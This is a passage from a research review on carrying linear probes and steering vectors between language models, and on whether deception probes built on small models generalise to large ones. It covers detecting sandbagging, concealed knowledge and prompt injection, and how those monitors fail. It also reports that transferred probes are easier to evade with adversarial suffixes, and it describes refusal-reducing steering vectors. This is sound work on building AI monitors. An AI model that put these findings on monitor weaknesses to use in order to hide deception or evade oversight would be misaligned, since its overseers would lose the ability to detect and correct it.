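If the transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.84 and the target's own probe has 0.90, subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from each gives a retention of 0.34/0.40, or 0.85. Retention is 0 for a probe at chance and above 1 for a probe that beats the target's own. Dividing 0.84 by 0.90 directly would give 0.93, but a probe at chance would then score 0.56.

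A probe with a retention of 0.85 can still make many more mistakes after transfer. In this example, probe error rises from 0.10 to 0.16, an increase of 60%. Sadeghi and Becker also convert AUROC into the distance between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations. This conversion assumes that both classes' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. By this measure, the transferred probe keeps 78% of the separation (1.41 compared with 1.81).

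Retention also depends on which of the target model's own probes is used for comparison, so a high figure may just mean that the comparison probe was weak. Alpman and Altun's transferred truth probe has an AUROC of 0.82. Its retention is 86% when compared with the target's mean-difference probe, but only 74% when compared with the target's logistic regression probe.

### Success without a shared representation

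Two probes can work equally well even if they point in unrelated directions. If true statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (0, 0), the perpendicular probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly. Alpman and Altun found something similar in real models. Their transferred probes for the difficulty of maths problems had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the target model's own probes, yet retained about 95% of the above-chance AUROC. High retention therefore shows that a direction works in the target model, but not that the target's own probe would learn the same direction.

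A flexible enough map can connect models that represent different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one image classifier on patches of plain colour and another on greyscale handwritten digits. They joined the early layers of the colour network to the later layers of the digit network with a small trainable layer. The combined network classified colour patches with 100% accuracy, because the joining layer only had to map each colour to activations that the digit network classifies as one of its ten digits. The same method also worked with clusters of random noise.

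That joining layer was trained on the task's labels, so it could learn whichever pairing gave the right answers. A map fitted on neutral text can't do this, so successful transfer through it is better evidence that the two models organise information in similar ways. But successful transfer doesn't show what the probe detects. A supposed truth probe that really detects how common a statement's words are would transfer well if both models represented word frequency. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that a meaningful comparison should test whether two models rely on the same cues in the input.

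A successful transfer from a small model to a large one shows that the large model contains roughly what the small model's probe detects, because a map can't create information that is absent from the target's activations. The large model may represent much more about the concept, and transfer in one direction doesn't show what the small model lacks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore requires good maps in both directions before treating two representations as equivalent for a task.

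A failed transfer is just as hard to interpret, because the models may share the concept even if the map fails to capture it. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in held-out neutral text but only 13% to 47% in the texts used to test the concepts. For this reason, the researchers don't conclude from a poor transfer that two models lack a shared representation.

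## What transferred probes and steering vectors retain

On most tasks, a transferred probe keeps more than 80% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe trained on the target model. But some transfers fail completely, even when a probe trained on the target does well. Steering vectors usually keep less, and the amount varies more. Most of the evidence comes from models with 3B to 20B parameters, and only two of the experiments below transfer a direction to a model more than ten times as large.

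### Probes carried between families

Sadeghi and Becker used affine maps at 44% of depth to transfer probes among Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which are from different model families. Transferred probes for truth and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the target model. Probes for whether the model could answer a question kept 89% to 96%.

The lowest figure, 81%, was for Llama's truth probe in Qwen. The transferred probe has an AUROC of about 0.87, compared with about 0.96 for Qwen's own probe, so it falls short of a perfect score of 1 by more than three times as much. The truth and sentiment probes kept only 65% to 79% when measured by the separation between the two classes instead of AUROC.

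Alpman and Altun tested more models and tasks. They fitted the rotations on 600 sentences at 60% of model depth. They started with two Qwen and two Gemma 4 models, which gives 12 ordered pairs, four of them within a family. Then they added Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which gives 18 more pairs, all across families. The table gives medians for mean-difference probes.

| What the probe detects | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, target's own | Retention, first 12 pairs | Retention, 18 cross-family pairs |
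|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.978 | 0.980 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them | 0.970 | 0.976 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard maths problems | 0.776 | 0.787 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True answers | 0.824 | 0.873 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

The AUROCs are for the first 12 pairs. Retention is about the same in both groups, so crossing families doesn't seem to reduce it much, although eight of the first 12 pairs also cross families.

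A monitor has to work at a particular threshold, and the transferred probes were further from perfect there than in the second row. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe requests, they caught 81% of unsafe requests across all 30 pairs, compared with 86% for the targets' own probes.

Transfer worked less well when the label depended on the target model's behaviour. In one task, the probe had to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-difference probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression. The sets of prompts that caused each model to change its answer overlapped only weakly, so a probe trained on the source model was partly predicting that model's behaviour instead of the target's.

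### Better-fitting maps did not carry probes better

Alpman and Altun compared rotations with five more flexible kinds of map, including ridge regression and neural networks. With 600 sentences, ridge regression's predicted activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the real ones, compared with 0.60 for the rotation. But mean-difference probes averaged an AUROC of 0.85 over the four tasks with ridge regression and 0.88 with the rotation. Every flexible map fitted the neutral text better than the rotation did, but probes transferred with it performed worse. The order was the same with 20,000 sentences.

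Rotations are not always the better choice. In Sadeghi and Becker's study, they did about as well as ridge regression in 10 of 12 cases but clearly worse for sentiment probes carried into Gemma, where rotations kept 57% and 76% and ridge regression kept 86% and 91%. This may be because Gemma 3's activations vary so unevenly across directions that a rotation, which does no stretching, cannot match them to another model's.

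These comparisons hold the two models fixed and change the map. Sadeghi and Becker's results hint that transfer also works better between models whose activations match more closely. The two maps from Gemma to other models fitted neutral text best, with R² of about 0.70, and probes transferred with them kept 89% to 91%. Probes transferred between other pairs kept 81% to 91%. This is weak evidence because there are only six maps and the differences are small.

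The kind of text mattered more than the amount. Going from 600 to 20,000 sentences from the same source raised the average AUROC for rotations by only about 0.01. Replacing the 600 sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and text in other languages raised the AUROC for prompt injection on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.78 to 0.89. Using unlabelled text from the task itself raised the AUROC for true answers from about 0.81 to 0.86.

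### Why mean-difference probes did best

In Alpman and Altun's first 12 pairs, transferred mean-difference probes beat logistic regression on unsafe requests (0.97 against 0.91), hard maths problems (0.78 against 0.70) and true answers (0.82 against 0.80), and tied on harmful requests. Logistic regression can give large weights to directions along which the activations vary little, and those directions cause two problems.

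Low-variance directions match less well between models. Across the four tasks, the rank correlation between a direction's variance and how closely it matched in the other model was 0.44 to 0.59. The data also determine these directions poorly. Two probes trained on separate halves of the data, with a strong adjustment for variance, had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 to 0.18, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for mean-difference probes.

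More training data should fix the second problem, so Alpman and Altun predicted that logistic regression would catch up as the source dataset grew. It didn't meet their criterion for this on any of the four tasks. On true answers, more training data raised a variance-adjusted probe's score from 0.83 to 0.89 in its own model but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.62 after transfer. The probe had apparently learned details specific to the source model. Tuning a probe for accuracy on the source model can therefore make it less useful in other models.

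On the unfamiliar prompt-injection dataset, however, logistic regression transferred better (0.84 against 0.78). The mean difference can also be a poor probe even before transfer, with an AUROC of only 0.596 for truth in Gemma-3-12B. Sadeghi and Becker found that Gemma's mean-difference probes reached only 0.52 to 0.58 in the other two models.

Sadeghi and Becker measured 81% to 91% retention on truth with probes that partly adjust for variance. At the same degree of adjustment, Alpman and Altun's results imply about 56% retention on the same benchmark. The gap is probably partly because Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on about 20 times as much text. In Alpman and Altun's study, extra text helped logistic regression more than it helped the mean difference, so the mean difference may be the safer choice mainly when data are scarce.

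### Trivia, safety and mathematics

Bakker and Louizos transferred probes through relative representations, which describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples. Their trivia and safety tests used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3B to 8B parameters, and their maths test used four models with 4B to 12B. The trivia and safety tests included transfers both within and between model families, while the maths test only included transfers between families. For each target model, they chose the source probe that did best on the other source models, so they needed no labels from the target to choose it.

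| What the probe predicts | Target's own standard probe | Target's own probe on angles | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

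The trivia figures are for two-option questions. For maths, retention is 88% relative to the target's own probe on angles but 100% relative to its standard probe.

The trivia results may overstate how well a truth probe transfers. The probe reads the activation just before the target model answers, and that activation also encodes which option the model is about to choose. Transferred probes predict this choice with an AUROC of at least 0.98. If the model usually answers correctly, a probe that detects its choice will also seem to detect the correct answer.

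This would explain why transfer works better into models that answer more accurately. It would also fit the main failure on TruthfulQA, where every probe transferred to Llama 3.2 3B scored near chance, although that model's own probe did well. Llama 3.2 3B is the least accurate of the six models on these questions. Scoring the transferred probes only on questions that the target model gets wrong would show whether they detect the correct answer or the target's own answer.

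Transfers to models outside the original groups were less reliable. The maths probe scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while probes newly trained on that model reached about 0.785. Toxic-chat probes scored 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B. Trivia probes transferred reliably to all three. Bakker and Louizos note that GPT-OSS, unlike the maths source models, sends each token through only some of its parameters, but they could not separate the effect of this from that of its other differences.

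Relative representations also did worse than rotations in a direct comparison. Alpman and Altun transferred logistic regression probes on their four tasks and got an average AUROC of 0.71 with Bakker and Louizos's relative representation method and 0.82 with rotations.

### From a small model to a larger one in the same family

Bakker and Louizos tested probe transfer across the widest gap in model size, using Llama 3 models on MMLU. A probe trained on the 1B model scored 0.948 on the 70B model, compared with 0.960 for a probe newly trained on the 70B model, a retention of 97%. Transfer from the 70B model to the 1B model was near chance.

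The 1B model's probe scored only 0.682 on the 1B model itself, so it was far more accurate on a model 70 times as large. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to develop probes on small models and use them on large ones. But the test used trivia questions, so the probe may again be detecting the option that the model is about to choose, which in the 70B model is usually the correct one. The result doesn't show that a probe for harmful requests or deception would transfer as well.

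Chen and colleagues transferred probes across a much smaller gap in model size, from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M. Averaged over eight classification datasets, the transferred probe was about as accurate as one trained on the 160M model.

They also transferred whole sparse autoencoders, with more mixed results. Moving one from Gemma 2 2B to 9B doubled the share of variance it left unexplained, from 0.21 to 0.42. But on Pythia 160M, further training from a transferred autoencoder reached high accuracy with 30% to 50% less computing power than training from scratch.

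Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly transferred well between GPT-2 small and medium. Features for meaning, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. If so, broad concepts might transfer to large models more reliably than narrow ones, but their experiment measured features only in these two small models.

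### A few labels on the target can do as well

Alpman and Altun also counted how many labelled examples a new probe on the target would need to match the transferred one.

| Task | One source model | Average over other families |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | At most 4 | 6 |
| Harmful requests | 19 | More than 64 |
| True answers | 21 | 27 |
| Hard maths problems | 57 | More than 64 |

The second column shows results for an average of mean-difference probes transferred from several source families. Averaging raised the median AUROC for true answers from 0.808 to 0.821, compared with 0.865 for the target's own probe.

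A developer who can label a few dozen examples may therefore gain little from a transferred direction. The gain could be even smaller on very large target models, because Wu and Wei found that larger models need fewer labels. Alpman and Altun also used the transferred direction as a starting point for a probe trained on a few target labels, but this approach met their standard for improvement on only one of the four tasks.

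### Steering within one family

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that models with the same tokenizer and training data have activations related by an affine map. They tested this by transferring steering vectors in both directions between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using maps fitted on about ten million tokens of general text, plus chat data for the post-trained models. In both directions, a transferred vector that reduces refusals had about the same effect as one computed in the target model.

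This is promising, but the test used only 15 responses at each steering strength and layers that the researchers had already found to work in both models. Their formula also wrongly adds the map's constant to the steering vector.

Chen and colleagues transferred vectors between the same pair of models to make the target model reply in another language. These vectors worked nearly as well as the target's own for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Lee and colleagues used their map between vocabularies to steer Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models.

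The largest steering test is in *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026). Vitenko built a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model double-check its reasoning less often, then mapped it to three larger Qwen3 models, using layers at about 70% of depth. Vitenko added the mapped direction at paragraph breaks while each larger model worked on maths problems.

| Model | Tokens saved, ordinary problems | Accuracy change, ordinary problems (points) | Accuracy change, competition problems (points) |
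|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The direction clearly has an effect in all four models, since random directions sent through the same maps made the reasoning longer. But the savings are similar partly because Vitenko tuned the steering strength separately for each target and chose the setting whose saving on development questions came closest to the source model's. The 235B model also uses only 22B of its parameters for each token, so the gap in size is smaller than it looks.

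Measuring retention requires building the same kind of vector in both models. Vitenko did this for the 8B model with mean-difference vectors. The vector transferred from the 1.7B model saved 22.0% of tokens and the 8B model's own vector saved 26.7%, so the transferred vector kept about 82% of the effect. Vitenko made no such comparison at 235B.

A tool for explaining activations transferred less well. In this tool, one model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from the description. The reconstructions captured 63% of the variance in the 1.7B model's activations, but only 33% in the 8B model's and 39% in the 30B model's. Some of this variance was lost in resizing, since mapping the 8B and 30B models' activations to the small model's width and back, with no text in between, kept only 58% and 69% of it. The descriptions also contained little about how the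 larger model differed from the small one. They only weakly reflected differences in how likely the two models were to start doubting (rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19).

### Steering between families

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, studied directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word. They fitted a rotation between language models from different families on the directions for 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map, which shows that stretching adds little for these directions. The 92% compares two transferred vectors, so it doesn't measure how much of the effect of the target model's own vector is retained.

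Sadeghi and Becker compared transferred steering vectors with the target model's own. The transferred vectors kept 44% to 69% of the effect for truth, 65% to 93% for sentiment, and 30% to 79% for making a model admit that it doesn't know an answer. On truth and sentiment, steering vectors kept less than probes did in 11 of 12 cases.

### Why steering and probing transfer unequally

Part of the difference arises because AUROC has a ceiling and steering effects don't. When Sadeghi and Becker instead measured probes by the separation between the classes, probes still kept more than steering vectors, but only in 9 of 12 cases.

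Errors in a map can also do more harm to a steering vector than to a probe. Suppose a map adds a wrong component along a direction in which the target's activations hardly vary. That component adds nearly the same amount to all of a probe's scores, so the differences between them hardly change. A steering vector with the same component pushes every activation in that direction, even though the activations normally vary little there. The push can disturb the model without changing the intended concept, and Sadeghi and Becker compared vectors at a fixed level of disturbance.

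Transferring a small model's probe to a large model uses a map from the large model's activations to the small model's, while transferring its steering vectors uses a map in the other direction. This difference may matter when the models differ in size. When Chen and colleagues fed Gemma 2 9B's mapped activations into the 2B model, the 2B model's next-token loss was 8% above normal. Feeding the 2B model's mapped activations into the 9B model raised the 9B model's loss by 39%.

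A direction can also work well for steering but poorly as a probe. Gemma-3-12B's mean-difference direction for truth barely works as a probe, but when Sadeghi and Becker transferred it to Llama and Qwen as a steering vector, it had 62% of the effect of Llama's own vector and 69% of the effect of Qwen's. A developer therefore can't use successful probe transfer as evidence that steering will transfer, or the reverse.

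### Size gap, layer pairing and concept

Very few of these experiments vary the size gap while holding everything else fixed. The Llama result covers a 70-fold gap on trivia questions, and Vitenko's covers three targets but only one steering behaviour. The within-family transfers of safety probes described above are all between models that differ in size by a factor of about three or less. Murphy and Brostow found that the arrangement of word directions becomes more similar across families as models grow to about 1B parameters, then levels off. Models well below 1B might therefore be poor sources for transfer, but Murphy and Brostow tested steering between language models only in pairs of similar size.

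Retention can depend heavily on the choice of layer. In Alpman and Altun's first 12 model pairs, moving from 60% to 50% of depth in both models cut retention for true answers from 86% to 59% but raised it for hard maths problems from 95% to 98%. Vitenko kept the source layer fixed and tried several layers in the 8B model. Layers 22 to 30 of 36 worked about equally well, but layer 18 was too weak. Bakker and Louizos found that using all layers at once was no more accurate overall than using single layers at matching depths. The other studies mostly use equal relative depths or a single pair of layers, so it is unclear whether the best pairing changes as the target model gets larger.

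Probes for harmful requests transferred best, truth probes transferred less well, and probes for a model's own behaviour gave the least predictable results. None of these experiments transferred a probe for deception or evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness would be an especially hard test. Manek found that the best layer for probing it was near the end of some small Qwen2.5 models but near the start of the larger ones, so matching layers by relative depth could pair a good layer with a bad one.

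## Whether probes on larger models hold up better when inputs change

A probe can score well on held-out examples of the kind it trained on and still fail on new topics, styles or forms of deception, even when the model stays the same. On familiar inputs, probe error usually falls as models grow, as Wu and Wei found. When the inputs change, probes for truth, grammar and spam still seem to do better on larger models, but there is little sign that probes for deception do.

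### How size can help on one test and hurt on another

A probe uses whatever separates its training classes. Suppose every deceptive reply in the training data is theatrical in tone and every honest reply is plain. Let each activation have two entries, one for deception and one for tone. In a small model, deceptive theatrical replies lie at (1, 0.8) and honest plain ones at (0, 0), so a mean-difference probe has the weight vector w = (1, 0.8). It scores the deceptive replies at 1.64 and the honest ones at 0.

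Now suppose the tones switch. Deceptive plain replies are at (1, 0) and score 1, while honest theatrical replies are at (0, 0.8) and score 0.64, so the probe still ranks them correctly.

A larger model might represent both deception and tone more strongly, with deceptive theatrical replies at (1.5, 2). The gap between deceptive and honest replies on familiar data then grows from 1.64 to 6.25. But when the tones are switched, deceptive replies score 2.25 and honest ones score 4, so the probe ranks them in the wrong order. It fails because the model's representation of tone grew more than that of deception.

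If deception had grown more than tone, the larger model's probe would have been more robust. A similar difference may explain why Marks and Tegmark's truth probes carried over to new topics better in the larger Llama-2 models. Wu and Wei's truth test, which holds out whole relations, gives a similar result, but its statements all share one short format, so it tests whether probes carry over to new topics but not to new styles.

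### Deception in eight new styles

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested deception probes on the post-trained Gemma 3 models with 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters. In the main dataset, a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Kumar recorded the activation at the last token of each reply and trained a logistic regression probe at every layer.

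On ordinary replies, the best layer's AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size, so larger models had almost no room to do better. The best layer ranged from 31% of the way through the 1B model to 97% of the way through the 4B model, but its position means little when scores are this close to 1.

Kumar then tested the same probes on eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 in the 4B model and to about chance (0.485) in the 27B model. This looks like inverse scaling, where larger models do worse.

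The difference between sizes almost disappeared when the training data was more varied. Kumar added four of the styles to the training set and tested the new probes on the other four. AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B model. For the 27B model, probe error fell from 0.515 to 0.017, although the first figure averages all eight styles and the second only the four unseen ones.

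Kumar concludes that the inverse scaling was an artifact of narrow training data. The experiment shows that both models' activations contain a signal that survives a change of style and that an ordinary linear probe can find. But the narrow data still gave a much worse probe on the 27B model than on the 4B one, and a developer who had only that data would face the same problem. Once both probes were close to perfect, any remaining effect of size would have been hard to see.

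It's unclear why the larger model did worse at first. Its probe may have relied more on some feature of the ordinary replies, as in the example above. Or the 27B model may be better at talking like a pirate, so that a change of style alters its activations more. Measuring how far each style moves the activations, relative to the distance between honest and deceptive replies, would help distinguish between these explanations.

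Between 29% and 41% of the replies labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the models sometimes answered correctly even when told to lie. The probes still scored almost perfectly against these labels, which suggests that they mostly detect the instruction to lie. They may therefore miss deception by a model that was not told to lie.

### One direction or several

Kumar also tested whether deception is represented along a single direction. One test trained a linear classifier on only the activations' first *k* principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most.

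| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.609 | 0.908 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.661 | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.804 | 0.938 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.672 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Kumar takes the low AUROCs at *k* = 1 as evidence for many weak features rather than a single direction. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as with Marks and Tegmark's plots, the direction of greatest variation may not be the one that separates the classes.

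An ordinary linear probe reads only one direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on these data, so a single direction is enough here. The table shows that this direction is spread over several principal components.

Testing a probe on another kind of deception is more informative. Kumar's other two datasets were role-playing scenarios and examples from MASK, a benchmark for measuring whether a model's answers contradict what it otherwise appears to believe. Kumar decided in advance that a general deception direction should reach an AUROC of 0.90 on a dataset it was not trained on, and the probes failed this test.

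The choice of layer doesn't explain the failure, even though the best layer differs between datasets. Kumar retrained the probes on the original data at the layer that was best for the new dataset. This lowered AUROC by 0.048 in the 12B model and 0.028 in the 27B model, leaving shortfalls of 0.336 and 0.425.

Kumar attributes the failure to different kinds of deception lying along different directions. But the probes would fail in the same way if each had learned the quirks of its own dataset. The style experiment is a reason to take this second explanation seriously, because the 27B probe's near-chance score there also looked like a missing signal until the training data became more varied.

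The probes might instead have been measuring how uncertain the model was about its next token. Kumar found a correlation of at most 0.454 between probe scores and this uncertainty, and removing the part of the score that uncertainty could predict lowered AUROC by no more than 0.004.

### From one deception dataset to another

The best-known positive result comes from a single large model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on this model with simple data, such as statements made under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on more realistic behaviour, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation) and hiding insider trading.

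The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. They tested only one model size, so they could not determine whether size was responsible for the good generalisation.

An independent test in 2026 ran the 70B model's replies through five smaller models: Llama 3 models with 1B, 3B and 8B parameters, and Gemma 2 models with 2B and 9B. Each probe was trained on one of three datasets, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, and tested on the other two. Average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 tests on a different dataset.

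Individual results varied widely around that average. Nineteen of the 30 tests scored 0.5 or more, while others were so far below 0.5 that the probe consistently ranked honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Probes trained on role-play did this in all five models when tested on sandbagging. In the Llama results, a probe's score on the familiar test was a poor predictor of its score on the unfamiliar one.

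| Model | Role-play probe on held-out role-play | Role-play probe on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.863 | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.908 | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.936 | 0.157 |

The largest Llama model has the best probe on role-play and the most strongly reversed one on sandbagging. In Gemma 2, however, the larger model's probe is less reversed (0.273, against 0.186 for the smaller model), so size has no consistent effect.

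The choice of tokens mattered more than the choice of model. These probes used the average activation over the whole reply. In a follow-up on the 3B model, averaging only the last four tokens raised AUROC on sandbagging from 0.221 to 0.577. That increase is about three times the difference between the best and worst of the five models.

The sandbagging dataset also contains a strong shortcut. In the follow-up's examples, the set of questions an item came from alone predicted its label with an AUROC of 0.946. This may be why even the 1B model's probe scored at least 0.99 when trained and tested on sandbagging.

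These results don't contradict those for the 70B model, because the smaller models were given text that another model had generated, and the tests processed the replies differently. Running the full set of tests on the 70B model, with the same choice of tokens, would show whether size makes the difference.

### The wording of the training prompts

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method on Gemma 2 9B. They trained a probe on the same factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689. On sandbagging it was 0.518, far below the 0.96 or more on Llama 70B.

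The two studies differ in model family and in the replies they tested, so the apparently large benefit of size may partly reflect those differences. Natarajan and colleagues' other results suggest that much of the problem came from the training data. When they trained probes on examples from each test dataset, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The 9B model's activations therefore contained enough information to separate the classes, although some of it may have come from shortcuts like the one in the sandbagging data.

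They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, factual statements, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the layer for 2.7%. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. Choosing the best of their deception-specific instructions for each dataset raised the 9B model's average from 0.689 to 0.797. Making that choice required the test labels, so the gain is an upper limit on what a developer could expect from these prompts.

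### The trend up to 405B parameters

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the middle layer of Llama 3 models from 1B to 405B parameters and Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B to detect lies. On familiar data, AUROC was above 0.98 for every model and tended to rise with size, more clearly in Llama than in Qwen3.

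They also trained probes on replies that the model itself had written and tested them on replies written by people or other models. The false alarm rate rose much more in Llama 70B than in the 8B model. When the training and test data matched, the rate stayed low in the 70B model. This comparison covers only two sizes, but it fits Kumar's finding that a mismatch can hurt probes more on larger models.

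### Grammar, spam and language proficiency

Results for other concepts are more favourable to large models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on one kind of grammatical error and tested them on others. The probes generalised widely, especially in larger models. Probes were still more accurate when trained and tested on the same kind of error, but this advantage was greatest in small and mid-sized models.

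In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam probes on e-mails and tested them on text messages, using Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. Probes on larger models tended to generalise better, although the 1.7B model beat the 4B one. The researchers tested each model's probe only on messages that the model classified correctly when asked. Smaller models may therefore have had easier test sets, which would make the benefit of size look smaller than it is. The researchers also probed only one layer per model, so an unlucky choice of layer could explain the 4B model's result.

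Probes for how well someone writes in a foreign language did not hold up better on larger models. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), accuracy rose with model size on familiar collections of learners' writing. On new collections, performance fell by 37.9%, and the best-performing model varied irregularly from layer to layer. The paper attributes this to the probes learning the language and topic of a text along with the writer's proficiency.

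Size may help most when the training examples differ in little besides the property being probed. For example, sentences that differ only in grammar give a probe little else to learn. In deception datasets, honest and deceptive examples often also differ in format, persona and instructions, and a larger model may represent these differences more clearly too.

### Training data or a different encoding

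These results could mean either that robustness depends mainly on the training data or that larger models encode concepts such as deception in ways that methods developed on small models miss.

Kumar's style experiment supports the first reading. If the 27B model had encoded deception in a way that a linear probe couldn't read, more varied examples would not have helped. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* found similar evidence in Llama 3.1 8B without adding training data. It used a language model to judge which principal components seemed to reflect deception in general, and trained probes on those alone. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable one on insider trading, and 25% on sandbagging. The model's activations already contained the useful directions, but the ordinary probe gave too much weight to others.

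But more varied data is not always enough. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify whether a reply was a lie. AUROC reached 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, and combining more datasets did not improve generalisation. These detectors were fine-tuned models, not linear probes, so they may have failed for different reasons than probes do.

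The results are compatible if training on varied examples helps only with the kinds of variation those examples cover. Kumar varied the style of replies and tested on new styles, but the deception was always a false answer the model was told to give. Hopkins and colleagues tested on new kinds of lie, such as a false explanation of the model's reasoning. Their detectors generalised best between settings that looked alike. A detector trained on a model's denials that it could draw pictures with text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

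The second reading has less direct support. *Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) found that classifiers given only a model's text could not reliably detect concealed knowledge in the largest models, so larger models may conceal some things better. But this is weak evidence about activations, which may still contain a signal when the text does not.

A milder version of the second reading is still plausible. Larger models may distinguish more finely between, say, lying on request and misleading someone for gain, so that a probe for one is less useful for the other. Kumar's shortfall between datasets was larger at 27B than at 12B, which fits this reading, but two models are too few to establish a trend. A better test would be to train probes on the same mixture of deception types at every model size and evaluate them on a type left out of training. If the larger models' probes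 still did worse, narrow training data could no longer fully explain the result.

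## Using small models to plan monitors for the largest ones

A developer who develops probes on small models can apply three things to a large one: the probes' trained weights, the recipe for training a new probe (which layer, what type of probe, how many labels), and a forecast of the new probe's accuracy. Evidence that one of these works on the large model doesn't show that the others will. For example, the forecast can be right even if no existing probe transfers to that model.

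| Carried upward | What the large model must still supply | Widest test in size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Activations on unlabelled text, and harmless examples for setting a threshold | Llama 3, 1B to 70B, trivia questions |
| Recipe | Activations on labelled examples | Qwen2.5, best layer for truth, 0.5B to 72B |
| Forecast | Nothing, until someone checks it | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–3B to 72B, several tasks |

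### Carrying the weights

Transferred probes usually keep most of their above-chance AUROC but occasionally fail completely. A monitor also needs a threshold, and the old model's threshold may not suit the new model. Alpman and Altun set a threshold using harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset and found that it flagged too many safe requests from a different dataset. They recommend setting the threshold on harmless traffic of the kind the monitor will process.

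Transferred probes also seem easier to evade. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the transferred probe caught 50% of prompt injections when an attacker had 20 tries at adding a suffix, compared with 83% for the target model's own probe. The transferred probe's AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.95 under the same attack.

Developers replace their models often, so a probe might have to be transferred more than once. Alpman and Altun transferred probes from one model to a second, then from the second to a third. The median probe kept 96% to almost 100% of the above-chance AUROC of a direct transfer, depending on the task, but the worst kept only 47%. Converting the original probe for each new model is safer than converting a probe that has already been converted.

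### Carrying the recipe

The choice of layer is the easiest part of a probe's setup to carry over from small models to larger ones. The best layer for probing truth in Qwen2.5 stays between 64% and 80% of depth, and a probe that uses all layers avoids the choice.

The best choice of tokens to probe also changes with model size. Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads only the last token with one that learns how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens, both at a single layer. With 100 labels, the last-token probe was better in all three Qwen2.5 models they tried. The learned-weight probe became better at about 3,200 labels on the 1.5B model, 1,000 on the 7B model and 320 on the 32B model. A developer with 1,000 labels who chose between the probes by testing them on the 1.5B model would therefore pick the worse one for the 32B model.

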